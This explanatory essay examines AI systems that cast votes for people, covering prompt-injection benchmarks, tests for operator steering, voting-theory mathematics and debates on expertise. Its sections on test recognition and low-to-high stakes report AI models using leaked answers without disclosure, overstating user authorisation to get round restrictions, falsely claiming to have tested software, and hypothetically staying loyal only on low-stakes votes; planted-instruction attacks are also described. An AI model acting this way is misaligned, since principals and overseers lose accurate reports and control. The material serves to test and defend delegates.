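| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

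The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others were between 24% and 53%.

Anthropic published these figures about its own products, but later independent results also show strong resistance among the leading models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports Gray Swan's results for newer models. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with an attack success rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate was 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model that anyone can download and run. A principal who runs an open model at home to keep a company from steering it may therefore have a delegate that is vulnerable to manipulation by strangers.

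A good result on known attacks also says less about new ones. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. By September, after Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the figure for the same model was 4.8%. (The comparison isn't exact, because the September test passed some requests to an older model.)

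Anthropic also tested Opus 5 on 40 coding tasks against an automated attacker that learns from experience and gets 200 attempts at each. Only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker broke into 13 of the tasks. It would have broken into about 27 if every attempt had had the same chance of success, so some tasks were much more vulnerable than others. Extra filters that inspect incoming text cut the number of tasks broken into to four. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up and risk detection if they keep trying. Private instructions therefore give a delegate some protection, but the risk of detection gives it hardly any, because a campaign can rehearse on its own copy.

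Resistance to prompt injection can also get worse when a company updates its model. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi noted some backsliding in that version and thought Anthropic had probably caused it by removing some training on such attacks to avoid making the model dishonest.

Vendors sometimes advertise how many attacks they have tested, but that number is a poor guide to how well a system resists manipulation. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes researchers who used two automated tools to attack a small model and then retrained it on the attacks that worked. One tool found 7,132 and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, which hijacked up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated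 a few tricks in different words. Forty tasks is a small test, but the same pattern appeared in three of their four set-ups. A principal could learn more by asking a vendor how many kinds of attack it has tried.

These benchmarks test whether an attacker can get a system to leak private data, destroy files or make payments, but none of them measures votes. A second layer of software can often recognise and block the actions they test. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* explains that fixed rules restrict which web addresses Gemini can open, because no detector catches every planted instruction. Such rules can't stop a manipulated yes vote, because it looks just like an honest one. A filter that looks for commands could also easily miss Hall's Disney passage, which contained claims about who supported the idea.

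Gudiño-Rosero, whose digital twins predicted Brazilian voters' choices, has studied attacks in a setting closer to voting. His data came from a 2023 British experiment in which people discussed political questions. He tested text planted to amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus statement an LLM wrote for the group. He concludes that reasoning makes models more robust to such attacks.

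### Tests a principal can run

A principal can copy Hall's method without technical skill by editing proposals on which the delegate's vote is known and asking it to vote again.

| Change to the proposal | Should the vote change? |
|---|---|
| The same content in other words | No |
| A claim that major investors or well-known groups support it | Only if the principal cares about their support and another source confirms it |
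| An instruction addressed to AI systems | No, and the delegate should report it |
| A higher cost, or a new exemption for small firms | Possibly |

The last row is needed because a delegate that votes no on everything would pass the other three. Overcautious defences have a similar flaw. Help Net Security describes a filter that discards any document it flags as suspicious. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more attempts than the researchers' own method, but the system it protected completed the user's real task only 16% of the time. If a delegate abstains whenever something looks suspicious, an opponent of a measure can cancel its yes vote by planting an easily detected instruction on a web page the delegate is likely to read.

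Testers should give each version to the delegate several times. If the delegate votes no on the original in all 20 runs and yes on the edited version in 14 of 20, the edit almost certainly caused the change.

Hall recommends instructing the delegate to focus on what a proposal would require and to discount claims about who supports it. People are susceptible to such claims too, and he cites research suggesting that an ISS recommendation might shift a vote by 20 percentage points. Some principals reasonably want to follow an organisation they trust. Their delegate should look up that organisation's position rather than rely on the sponsor's account, because sponsors have an incentive to exaggerate support for their proposals.

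Recording the delegate's forecasts as well as its votes helps detect manipulation. Suppose it puts the risk of job losses from the minimum-wage measure at 45%, which gives the first voter an expected score of −0.6 and a no vote. After someone adds a paragraph listing the measure's supporters, the forecast falls to 30%, the score rises to +0.6 and the vote changes to yes. The paragraph contains no evidence about jobs, so the change in the forecast is a mistake. The principal could spot the same mistake even if the forecast had fallen only to 40%, which wouldn't have changed the vote.

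Hall also wants AI companies to build tools that warn users when a recommendation depends on phrasing. A delegate could have a different model reword each proposal five times, vote on all the versions, and return the question to the principal if its votes differ. Some warnings wouldn't matter. For example, when a forecast is very close to the first voter's flipping point of 37.5%, that voter loses little by voting the wrong way. The tool should therefore rank warnings by how much the principal stands to lose.

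Rewording should weaken phrases tuned to a particular model, but it won't remove false claims. To catch those, the delegate can vote a second time on a list of the legal changes the measure would make, without the findings and arguments. The principal should look into any measure where the two votes differ.

### Steering by the developer or operator

The developer that trains the model and the operator that runs the delegate can influence its votes more easily than any outsider. An operator normally writes standing instructions that the principal never sees, and one sentence in them may be enough to change the delegate's votes. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, changing only the instruction about how to vote on a person's behalf changed many of the votes. The models also gave a reason for every vote, so a steered delegate could presumably still give a plausible explanation.

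Hall similarly concludes from the sensitivity of his ISS imitation that JPMorgan can't avoid ideology by replacing proxy advisers with its own AI tool, because somebody still has to decide which principles the tool follows.

A model might refuse an instruction to mislead its principal, but a principal shouldn't count on that. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, would contradict its own beliefs under pressure. It did so more often than other recent Claude models did, mainly when the operator told it to. In its reasoning, it recognized that the claims were false but considered them harmless. One was that the moon landing was faked. A model might well take a proposal that affects billions of dollars more seriously, but it might also regard one small investor's vote as harmless.

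An ordinary fidelity test is unlikely to catch selective steering. If an operator interferes only with the five votes in 100 that affect its business, the delegate's agreement with the principal falls by at most five percentage points, which is within the margin of error of a 100-vote test. The principal has to look at those votes separately. One method is to swap names, so that a proposal about the operator's client appears to concern a competitor, and see whether the vote changes.

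Another test is to give the same instructions to a rival company's model and examine the disagreements. Suppose the two systems disagree on 12 of 100 proposals, and six of those are among the ten that involve the operator's clients. If disagreements fell at random, the chance of six or more involving clients would be less than 1 in 5,000. The operator should have to explain the pattern, though the explanation might be innocent, such as better information about companies it works with.

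### Systems that recognise a test

A system may also behave differently when it is being tested, and models increasingly notice tests. Anthropic's document on Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than its predecessors did. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Mythos 5, that model's sister version, recognised tests or reasoned about being graded at significant rates.

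Counting how often a model says it suspects a test misses cases where it doesn't mention its suspicion. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated exchange spanning months, the model supported a user who had become heavily dependent on it. It behaved well, refusing to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. Nothing in the conversation mentioned grading, but the tool's translations described the conversation as a scored exercise.

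Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. In other cases, the model took an unauthorised action while the translations suggested it thought its situation was fake. It might have behaved better if it had believed the situation was real. Anthropic didn't consider any of these findings a sign of serious misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. The translations came from an early version of the model, mostly from conversations that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common such behaviour is.

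A delegate can easily recognise a fidelity test on 100 old ballot measures from other states as a test. The principal can make it less obvious by running real and practice votes through the same process, in the same format, and having a separate program decide afterwards which ones to submit. The principal must also keep the test material where the delegate can't access it. When Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks whose solutions were somewhere in the files, the model used a leaked answer without saying so 70% of the time. A delegate with access to the principal's documents could find the held-back votes there and score very well by copying them.

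Delegates may also exceed their authority. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. The model did this to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. The equivalent for a delegate would be voting on a question outside its mandate because it assumed the principal would approve. The principal can include a few such questions in the test and check that the delegate hands them back.

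### From low stakes to high stakes

Even a long record of loyal voting is weak evidence of how a delegate will vote when a lot of money is at stake. An operator that planned to betray its clients would gain nothing by doing so on a routine vote to reappoint an auditor. It would wait for a contested merger, and until then its record would look the same as an honest operator's. An AI system with goals of its own could do the same, if it could tell which votes matter.

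Suppose a principal thinks there is a 90% chance that a delegate is loyal, an 8% chance that it is careless and gets one vote in ten wrong, and a 2% chance that it is loyal only when the stakes are low. The principal then checks 100 low-stakes votes and finds no errors. A careless delegate would pass this check about three times in 100,000, while a loyal delegate and one that is loyal only at low stakes would always pass it.

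| Delegate | Before the votes | After 100 correct votes |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal | 90% | 97.8% |
| Careless | 8% | Almost 0 |
| Loyal only at low stakes | 2% | 2.2% |

The record all but rules out carelessness, but the chance of hidden disloyalty goes up slightly, and another 1,000 correct votes wouldn't reduce it.

How much this matters depends on the 2%. A system can be disloyal in this way only if it can recognise high stakes and has a reason to act differently when it sees them. Human operators clearly meet the first condition and may meet the second. The case against current models is weaker, since Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-term strategic deception. But Anthropic also found the model unusually good at completing side tasks undetected when told to, and says that a clever enough model could fool its assessments.

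Examining a model's internal activity provides evidence that doesn't depend on how the model chooses to act. In one case, Mythos 5.1 claimed to have tested some game software, but translations of its internal activity indicated that it knew it hadn't. Similar translations might reveal that a delegate was weighing its operator's interests. But the method is new, and the translations may be wrong. The developer also usually controls access to the model's internals, so the method would do little to reassure a principal who distrusts the developer.

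Independent audits address that problem. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test questions private to keep them out of training data, and publishes every result. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself. It developed 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, although Nvidia's poor result on planted instructions suggests that the company didn't get favourable treatment. The tracker doesn't test voting, so an auditor of delegates would also have to read the operator's standing instructions and compare them with the votes. Auditors who use AI should choose a model from a different company than the delegate's. Mythos 5.1 graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently when told that it came from another copy of Claude, though only by 0.1 points out of 10.

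The principal can also raise the stakes gradually. Suppose a fund first gives the delegate votes on $1 million of shares and doubles the amount each quarter, and the operator will start cheating once the votes cover more than $20 million. The fund reaches $16 million safely and gets cheated at $32 million, which is much better than being cheated on $1 billion at the start. Doubling limits the first disloyal vote to at most twice the amount at which disloyalty begins. This works only if the fund keeps checking votes as the amounts grow and notices the cheating. It also assumes that the operator cares about this fund alone. An operator with a million small clients may treat their votes as one very large block, even though each client thinks the stakes are low.

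## Working out what happens when many voters use the same system

Votes cast by one system form a bloc even when its operator is honest, because each of the system's mistakes affects all its users' votes at once. People who decide for themselves make more mistakes, but many of those cancel out in the count. A delegate can therefore be much more accurate than every voter who uses it and still make the group's decision worse.

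### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the underlying result in 1785. It assumes that one of two options is right, that each voter is more likely than not to pick it, and that voters make their mistakes independently. Under those conditions, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 551 of them vote correctly on average, 50 more than a majority needs. The standard deviation of that number is √(1,001 × 0.55 × 0.45), or about 16. The majority is wrong only when the number of correct votes falls more than three standard deviations below average, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

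Now let 100 of these voters delegate to one AI that is right 90% of the time. About 496 of the other 901 vote correctly. If the AI is right, its 100 votes make the result safe. If it is wrong, the correct side needs 501 votes from those 901 people, and it gets them only 37% of the time. The majority's chance of being right is then

0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 37% = 93.7%.

| Voters who delegate | Average accuracy of a vote | Majority is right |
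|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 56.7% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 58.5% | 93.7% |
| 200 | 62.0% | 90.0% |

From each row to the next, the average vote gets better but the group's decision gets worse. With 200 votes, the AI decides the result, so the group is exactly as reliable as the AI.

When the AI is wrong, the other voters can outvote it only if those who are right make up a majority of all voters. If the AI holds a share *s* of the votes and each other voter is right with probability *p*, they can expect to outvote it when (1 − *s*) × *p* is more than one-half. At 55% accuracy, this condition fails once *s* passes 9.1%, however many people vote. In an electorate of ten million such voters, a system with 10% of the votes would decide the outcome almost every time.

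A small amount of delegation helps. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that independent voters should have weights proportional to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This is 2.20 for the AI and 0.20 for each person, so the AI should have about as much weight as 11 people. If ten voters delegate, the majority errs about once in 2,200 votes, compared with once in 1,300 if nobody delegates.

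Each of the 200 delegating voters acted reasonably, swapping a 55% chance of being right for a 90% chance. The harm comes from so many of them using the same system, and with a secret ballot they can't see how many others chose it.

### When voters share errors

Real voters read the same headlines and believe some of the same false things, so their mistakes don't all cancel out. If each of the 1,001 voters is right only 48% of the time, the majority is right about 10% of the time. That figure rises to 59% if 50 voters delegate to the AI, 89% if 100 do and 90% if 200 do.

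Misleading claims can make a majority less reliable even when voters are better than chance on average. Suppose each voter is right 58% of the time on seven questions in ten, but only 48% of the time on the other three, where a misleading claim affects everyone. Their average accuracy is 55%, but the majority is right only 73% of the time because it nearly always fails on the questions with a misleading claim. An AI that is right 90% of the time would do better even if it decided every vote.

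To find out which case holds, researchers could ask a group of voters to predict outcomes that can later be clearly checked, such as whether a new tax will raise what the budget office expects. If the voters err independently and are right 55% of the time, the share who are right should stay between about 52% and 58% on nearly every question. Swings from 35% to 75% would mean that they share errors or that the questions differ a lot in difficulty, which harms the majority's accuracy just as much. A simpler test is to count the majority's mistakes. A group whose majority is right 99.9% of the time would almost certainly answer 20 out of 20 questions correctly, while one whose majority is right 73% of the time would do so about once in 500 attempts.

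That evidence doesn't seem to exist for ballot measures. DellaVigna and Vivalt found that people overestimate the effects of social programmes on average, which suggests that shared errors are common in policy. Most electorates probably fall somewhere between the two cases, and where they fall may well differ by subject.

An AI's average accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing a delegate when errors are shared. In *Liquid democracy under vote correlation*, Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues (2026) study voters who choose a delegate before the release of a public report that may be accurate or misleading. They prove that choosing the delegate with the highest average accuracy can make the group worse off, and that a good rule may send votes to a delegate who is less accurate on average.

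In the example with misleading claims, suppose system A is right on 95% of ordinary questions and 60% of those with a misleading claim, while system B is right on 85% and 80%. A has the better average, 84.5% against 83.5%, but the voters hardly need help on ordinary questions. If 100 of them delegate to A, the majority is right about 87% of the time, compared with about 93% if they delegate to B. A principal should therefore ask how a system did on questions where the news coverage turned out to be wrong. The most cautious rule that Gilbert and colleagues analyse is to delegate only to someone more accurate than oneself in both situations.

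### Votes that also depend on values

The theorem applies only when there is a right answer, and a policy vote has one only if people agree on what they want. The two minimum-wage voters should vote differently given the same 25% forecast, and neither is mistaken.

An error in a shared system changes fewer votes than the number of users suggests, provided that each delegate applies its own principal's values. If the system puts the risk of job losses at 25% when it is really 40%, the only principals who get the wrong vote are those whose flipping point, the risk at which their vote should change, is between those two figures. If the flipping points of 200 users are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the error changes about 30 votes. A system that falls back on its own values, as the models acting as trustees in *From Delegates to Trustees* often seemed to do, would turn many more of the 200 votes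 in one direction.

### What the theory of liquid democracy says

Most of the mathematics on this problem comes from research on liquid democracy, where the delegates are other voters. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia's *Liquid Democracy* assumes a question with a right answer, such as which of two economic policies will lead to higher GDP in ten years. People can delegate only to acquaintances who are better informed than they are, which ought to guarantee an improvement.

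Kahng and colleagues set two modest requirements for a method of delegating votes. "Positive gain" means that it clearly beats direct voting in at least some large groups. "Do no harm" means that any loss compared with direct voting shrinks to zero as the group grows. They prove that no method can meet both requirements if people choose delegates by looking only at their own acquaintances. For any such method that sometimes helps, there is a social network in which a few people collect so many votes that their mistakes decide the result.

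The simplest such network is a star, with one well-informed person known to everyone else. *When is Liquid Democracy Possible?* (Chatterjee, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a star in which that person is right four-fifths of the time and each of the others two-thirds of the time. If everyone votes directly, a large group is almost certain to be right. If everyone delegates to the person at the centre, the group is right only four-fifths of the time.

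Other results are more favourable. Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, assume that voters may have heard of experts they don't know personally, so anyone can delegate to anyone. They analyse three patterns:

- Each voter has the same chance of delegating and picks at random among people who are better informed.
- Less competent voters are more likely to delegate, and they pick anyone at random.
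- Each voter has the same chance of delegating and leans towards more competent people.

All three patterns satisfy versions of both requirements. The votes spread out enough that the largest block becomes a negligible share of a large electorate. In the second and third patterns, that block grows only with the logarithm of the number of voters. Chatterjee and colleagues likewise find that delegation works in networks where nobody has far more connections than anyone else.

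These reassuring results don't apply to AI delegates, because they depend on voters delegating to thousands of different people. A popular chatbot is much closer to the centre of a star-shaped network, where many voters delegate to the same point. If it attracts a fixed percentage of voters, its share of the vote doesn't shrink as the electorate grows.

Voting power has also become concentrated among human delegates. The German Pirate Party used liquid democracy for internal decisions, and one member, a linguistics professor, collected so many delegations that *Der Spiegel* said his "vote was like a decree". A study of the party by Kling and others found that such powerful members voted reasonably and didn't abuse their position.

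In *A Contribution to the Defense of Liquid Democracy*, Butterworth and Booth (2023) argue that voters will gradually learn from past votes which experts to trust. But the party data they cite suggest that many voters stopped paying attention. By 2014, delegated votes made up about 80% of the total, while only about 10% of registered users were still active. Most of these were presumably standing delegations that nobody was reviewing. Voters who have stopped checking are unlikely to notice that their delegate has got worse, and an AI delegate can get worse suddenly when its developer replaces the model. Butterworth and Booth themselves want limits that spread voting power.

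### People delegate too much

In principle, voters could avoid the problem by delegating sparingly. In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) prove that in any finite group with known experts and at least two other voters, some amount of delegation beats having everyone vote. They then tested whether people delegate that amount.

In the first experiment, 300 participants, mostly students, voted on which of two boxes held a prize. Each received a hint and knew its chance of being right, which was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. In theory, about 22% of the non-experts should delegate in groups of five with one expert, and 16% in groups of 15 with three. The possible gain was small. In the groups of five, delegation could have raised the chance of a correct decision from 71.7% to 73.1%.

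Participants delegated between two and three and a half times as often as they should have. In the small groups, even non-experts whose hint was at least 65% reliable delegated 37% of the time. When participants could abstain instead of delegating, non-experts with hints this reliable abstained only 9% of the time.

The groups' results were too close for a direct comparison to show which method was better, so Mooers and colleagues used the data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times and compared the two methods on the decisions where they disagreed. Ordinary majority voting did better than delegation in 70% of the simulations for groups of five and 67% for groups of 15. The gap in each simulation was usually modest. In a typical simulation with groups of five, majority voting got 54% of the disputed decisions right and delegation got 46%.

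The second experiment is closer to real voting because nobody knew how reliable anyone was. It had 550 online participants, who watched moving dots for one second and judged which way some of the dots were drifting. Majority voting beat delegation in 87% of simulations for groups of five, 97% for groups of 15 and 95% for groups of 125. Participants judged their own accuracy well but overrated the experts. They thought the experts were right 71% of the time, but the true figure was 63%. In a harder version, they thought the experts were right 70% of the time, but the true figure was 59%.

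Mooers and colleagues suspect "correlation neglect", which Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, define as treating related sources of information as independent. In their account, a participant compares a 55% hint with a 70% expert and forgets that others are delegating to the same expert. Mooers and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly, but it would apply at least as strongly to AI. A voter who reads that a system matches superforecasters has good reason to compare it with themselves, but nothing prompts them to consider how many other voters use it.

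### Whether different AI systems err independently

If 200 voters use four systems instead of one, the group gains four separate judgments only if the systems make different mistakes. The best measurements of shared mistakes come from tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, wrong answers chosen at random would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. Voters will mostly pick from the best models, so their systems are likely to share mistakes even if they choose different companies.

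Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answer 12,032 exam questions 128 times each. They split the answers to each question into 16 groups of eight and took the most common answer in each group as that group's vote. The most accurate group was right on 36% of the questions. If 16 groups with about that accuracy erred independently, at least one would be right on practically every question. But all 16 were wrong on 55% of them. A thousand voters who consult the same model in separate chats therefore get about as much independent advice as they would from one adviser.

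The evidence on political questions is more mixed. In Miyazaki and Hall's Japanese experiment, models from different companies mostly recommended the same party to voters with left-wing views on social insurance, but disagreed on which party to recommend to voters who wanted to keep the consumption tax. Enríquez and colleagues also cite evidence that LLMs lean towards Western cultural values, and switching provider may not correct this.

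A principal who has two systems' records on the same questions can check them for shared errors. If each system is wrong on 10% of 300 questions and the errors are independent, both should be wrong on the same question about three times. If that happens 15 times, they share half their errors. Until someone runs this test on policy forecasts, two systems that agree shouldn't count as two opinions. For example, FutureSearch and Preseen gave the US-China treaty similarly low chances, but they may have read the same articles and made the same mistake.

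### Caps, several providers and partial delegation

The table compares what could happen if 200 of the 1,001 voters want to use an AI that is right 90% of the time. "Share half their errors" means all four systems fail together on 5% of questions and make their other mistakes independently.

| What the 200 voters do | Majority right if people are right 55% of the time | Majority right if people are right 48% of the time |
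|---|---|---|
| Vote for themselves | 99.9% | 10.3% |
| Delegate to one system | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Delegate under a cap of 50 votes; the other 150 vote for themselves | 99.3% | 58.6% |
| Split evenly among four systems with independent errors | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Split evenly among four systems that share half their errors | 95.0% | 93.6% |
| Abstain | 99.8% | 12.9% |

A cap works well only if people are reasonably good judges. Using several systems helps whether or not they are, so it is the better choice when nobody knows how good people's judgment is. How much it helps depends on the errors the systems share, because adding providers does not help with questions that all of them get wrong.

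Capping how many votes a delegate can receive has theoretical support. Kahng and colleagues avoid their own impossibility result with GreedyCap, a method in which a central authority imposes such a cap. Caps are hard to enforce, however. A DAO's contract can cap each address, but an operator can open more addresses. In a public election, nobody can count how many voters copied the same chatbot's answers. A cap would also have to apply to the underlying model rather than the brand, since two companies may sell delegates that run on the same model.

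Spreading votes among providers needs less policing. A voter who has found three systems that pass their tests could pick one at random for each election and lose almost nothing by it. Kahng and colleagues describe a more organised version by Gölz and others, in which each voter names several acceptable delegates and a central program chooses among them to keep the largest block small. A fund that offers its investors AI delegates could do this easily. Left to themselves, most people will probably choose whichever system is most popular or tops the latest ranking.

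Voters can also delegate only part of their votes. A DAO member can let the AI vote with a quarter of their tokens and vote the rest personally. A citizen can't split a single vote, but can delegate a random quarter of the measures. If all 200 voters do either, the AI casts about 50 votes on each question, so the result is nearly the same as with the cap, but nobody has to enforce a cap. The drawback is that voters still have to study the questions they vote on personally.

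Confidence might be a better guide than a fixed fraction to how much of a vote to keep. In the exam test by Sakai and colleagues, each group of eight answers kept more of its vote when the answers agreed and passed the rest to groups with similar reasoning. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%, a small but statistically clear gain. Since every answer came from one model, the result is weak evidence of how well people and several AI systems would combine.

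Abstaining deserves more attention than it gets. In the 55% case, it does the group almost no harm, because the abstainers' influence passes to everyone who votes instead of to one system. Abstention also did better than delegation in both of Mooers and colleagues' experiments. But it helps little when most people are wrong, and it works better when voters share a goal than when their interests conflict. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) reports a simulation based on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau over which local projects to fund. In it, abstention changed four of the 16 winning projects.

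### Comparison with proxy advisers

Shareholder voting is already concentrated in this way around the proxy advisers ISS and Glass Lewis. If an ISS recommendation shifts a vote by 20 percentage points, as the research Hall cites suggests it might, ISS decides the outcome of any proposal that would get between 30% and 50% support if ISS opposed it. If a fifth of the votes follow ISS as a block, the other shareholders can reliably outvote a bad recommendation only if each of them is right more than 62.5% of the time.

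AI delegates could make voting advice less concentrated than it is among proxy advisers. There are more leading AI developers than dominant proxy advisers, and a fund manager that builds its own tool, as JPMorgan did with Proxy IQ, adds another judgment if the tool makes different mistakes from the others. AI could also increase concentration, because several fund managers might leave ISS and Glass Lewis for in-house tools that all run on the same model, the kind of dependence Gary Gensler warned about. Proxy advisers also serve mainly institutions, while the same chatbot could advise a pension fund, the fund's individual investors and the voters in a city election.

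Mooers and colleagues cite work by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro on when an investor with a large block of shares should withhold some of its votes so that the result better reflects what smaller shareholders know. An AI provider could in principle do the same when its clients hold a large share of a company, although clients who wanted those votes cast would have reason to object.

Easy access to advice may also make people who still vote for themselves less accurate. Economists have asked whether proxy advisers discourage shareholders from doing their own research, and an AI that answers in seconds could have a stronger effect. If the remaining voters become less careful and their accuracy falls from 55% to 52%, the share of votes at which a single system decides the outcome drops from 9.1% to 3.8%.

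## Deciding whether accuracy is reason enough to delegate

Suppose a delegate forecasts well, knows its principal's values, resists manipulation and has few other users. The case for letting it vote then looks simple:

1. Some answers to a policy question are better than others.
2. The system finds the better answers more reliably than I do.
3. I should use the more reliable method.
4. So I should let the system cast my vote.

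This resembles an old argument for giving experts more political power. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* sets out a version that his fellow philosopher David Estlund constructed to criticise it. In this version, if some outcomes are better than others, and some people are better at finding them, then decisions seem more legitimate when those people make them. The argument about delegates is more modest because it concerns only one person's vote, but it has some of the same weak points.

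### Testing the premises

The first premise is true if "better" means better by the voter's own values, which differed between the two minimum-wage voters. The second premise is therefore true only if the system applies the voter's values well, in addition to forecasting well.

Estlund raised a related problem in a 2006 *Cato Unbound* debate with the economist Bryan Caplan about giving economists more political power. He wrote that political decisions are usually moral ones too, and that educated people may have other traits that distort their moral judgment. Caplan's research had controlled for race, class, gender and religion, but Estlund thought people could reasonably suspect factors that nobody had thought to check. People could reasonably suspect the same of an LLM. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, the models were knowledgeable, but their default answers were liberal. A principal can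 correct for that bias, but not for biases they haven't looked for.

Some made-up numbers show how forecasts and values combine. Say the system's forecasts are good enough to settle a vote correctly 90% of the time, and the voter's own forecasts 70% of the time. The voter applies their own values correctly 98% of the time and the system does so 80% of the time. If these errors are independent and a vote is right only when both parts are, the results are:

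| Who forecasts | Who applies the values | Vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| Voter | Voter | 69% |
| System | System | 72% |
| System | Voter | 88% |

Delegating is slightly better than voting unaided, though it would be worse if the system got the voter's values right less than 76% of the time. Taking the system's forecast as advice and making the decision oneself is much better than either. Under the third premise, the voter should use the more reliable method, which here is taking advice. The argument's conclusion follows only because advice is left out of the comparison.

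The 88% figure assumes that the voter accepts every forecast, which people often don't. Danaher cites Tyler Cowen's observation that top chess players can be poor partners for a chess computer because they second-guess it too much. If the voter replaces the system's forecast with their own a third of the time, the figure falls to 82%. A delegate would need to apply the voter's values correctly about 91% of the time to match that.

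Reading advice takes time, however, and an investor who can vote at hundreds of companies won't read a forecast for each proposal. An investor who doesn't delegate will realistically either follow the board or not vote. An AI's competence is a much stronger reason to delegate votes like these than to delegate a vote on a minimum-wage measure that the voter cares about and could study in an evening.

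The third premise also has exceptions. A method that is more reliable for each voter can be worse for the group if many voters share its errors. How people decide can also affect which options they have. *Estlund on Epistocracy* points out that non-experts who choose imperfectly from a good set of options may do better than experts who choose perfectly from a bad one. Suppose a town's delegates correctly pick the better of two housing plans. If residents had debated the plans at a public meeting, someone might have proposed a third plan, and even a poor version of it would have beaten both.

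### What good AI advice could do for politics

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, is hopeful on the 80,000 Hours podcast that trustworthy AI could help voters choose between parties. Voters find it hard to tell which politicians deserve credit or blame. A government doesn't cause a hurricane, for example, but it may respond badly to one. Shulman imagines voters asking an AI they can trust which party would leave them better off in four years, by their own standards. He thinks the political effect could be "absolutely enormous" if even 5% of voters acted as swing voters based on the answers.

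The arithmetic supports Shulman. If a party that has governed badly is on course to win by 52% to 48%, and 5% of all voters switch to its opponent, it loses by 47% to 53%. Politicians who expected this would have a strong reason to govern well. But answering Shulman's question requires a causal forecast about a government that may never take office, which is the hardest kind to check. And if the 5% all followed the same mistaken forecast, they could remove a good government just as easily.

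Shulman thinks the main difficulty is trust, since a person who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt the answer. He suggests that computer scientists on the left and the right each train a model to predict events accurately, then examine its internal workings to find out what it represents as true. If the models gave the same answers, even people who couldn't follow the methods would have some reason to believe them. He compares this to scientists of different religions agreeing on when the dinosaurs lived.

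Agreement of this kind would be good evidence that neither side had rigged its model, though both models could still have learned the same mistake from the same texts. Voters could also concentrate on the questions on which the models disagreed. Shulman concedes that others will build deceptive systems and make the same claims for them, so a bystander without technical skills may not know whom to believe. His proposal depends on checks by institutions that each side already trusts.

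Most of the benefits Shulman describes require only advice from AI, but AI Frontiers gives reasons for delegating votes as well. Politicians learn little from elections about what voters want, and a popular idea can fail because a measure was badly worded, leaving its supporters to wait years for another chance. AI proxies could vote far more often and consider many versions of a measure, which partly answers the worry about a poor set of options. Equal access to proxies could also help less affluent people, who tend to vote less.

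The comparison changes again when a delegate votes for someone who would otherwise stay at home, because it doesn't replace any human judgment. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of whether artificial delegates that had learned how participants vote could stand in for absent participants in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on public spending.

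Lavi makes the boldest case, but she assumes that developers have already fixed errors, bias and safety problems, so she is arguing for the value of reliable delegates, not for using current ones. She admits that only leaders willing to give up power would introduce her system, and she defends working on it anyway with a version of Pascal's wager. Developing the system creates at least a small chance of a much better democracy, and that chance is lost if nobody develops it. The wager leaves out the possibility that someone develops the system and its operator uses it to gain power. Lavi herself warns that AI's current owners want political power, so that possibility can't be dismissed as remote.

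### Does knowing better give the right to decide?

Estlund's best-known objection is that being right doesn't by itself give someone authority. He calls the inference from "I'm right about what the law should be" to "I should rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" If being right were enough, he argues, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism was true. He thinks expertise justifies authority only if people with a wide range of reasonable views, including mistaken ones, could accept the claim to expertise.

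In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), Caplan replies that "because I know best" seems a better answer than "because there are more of us". He also suspects that Estlund's test comes close to assuming that democracy is right.

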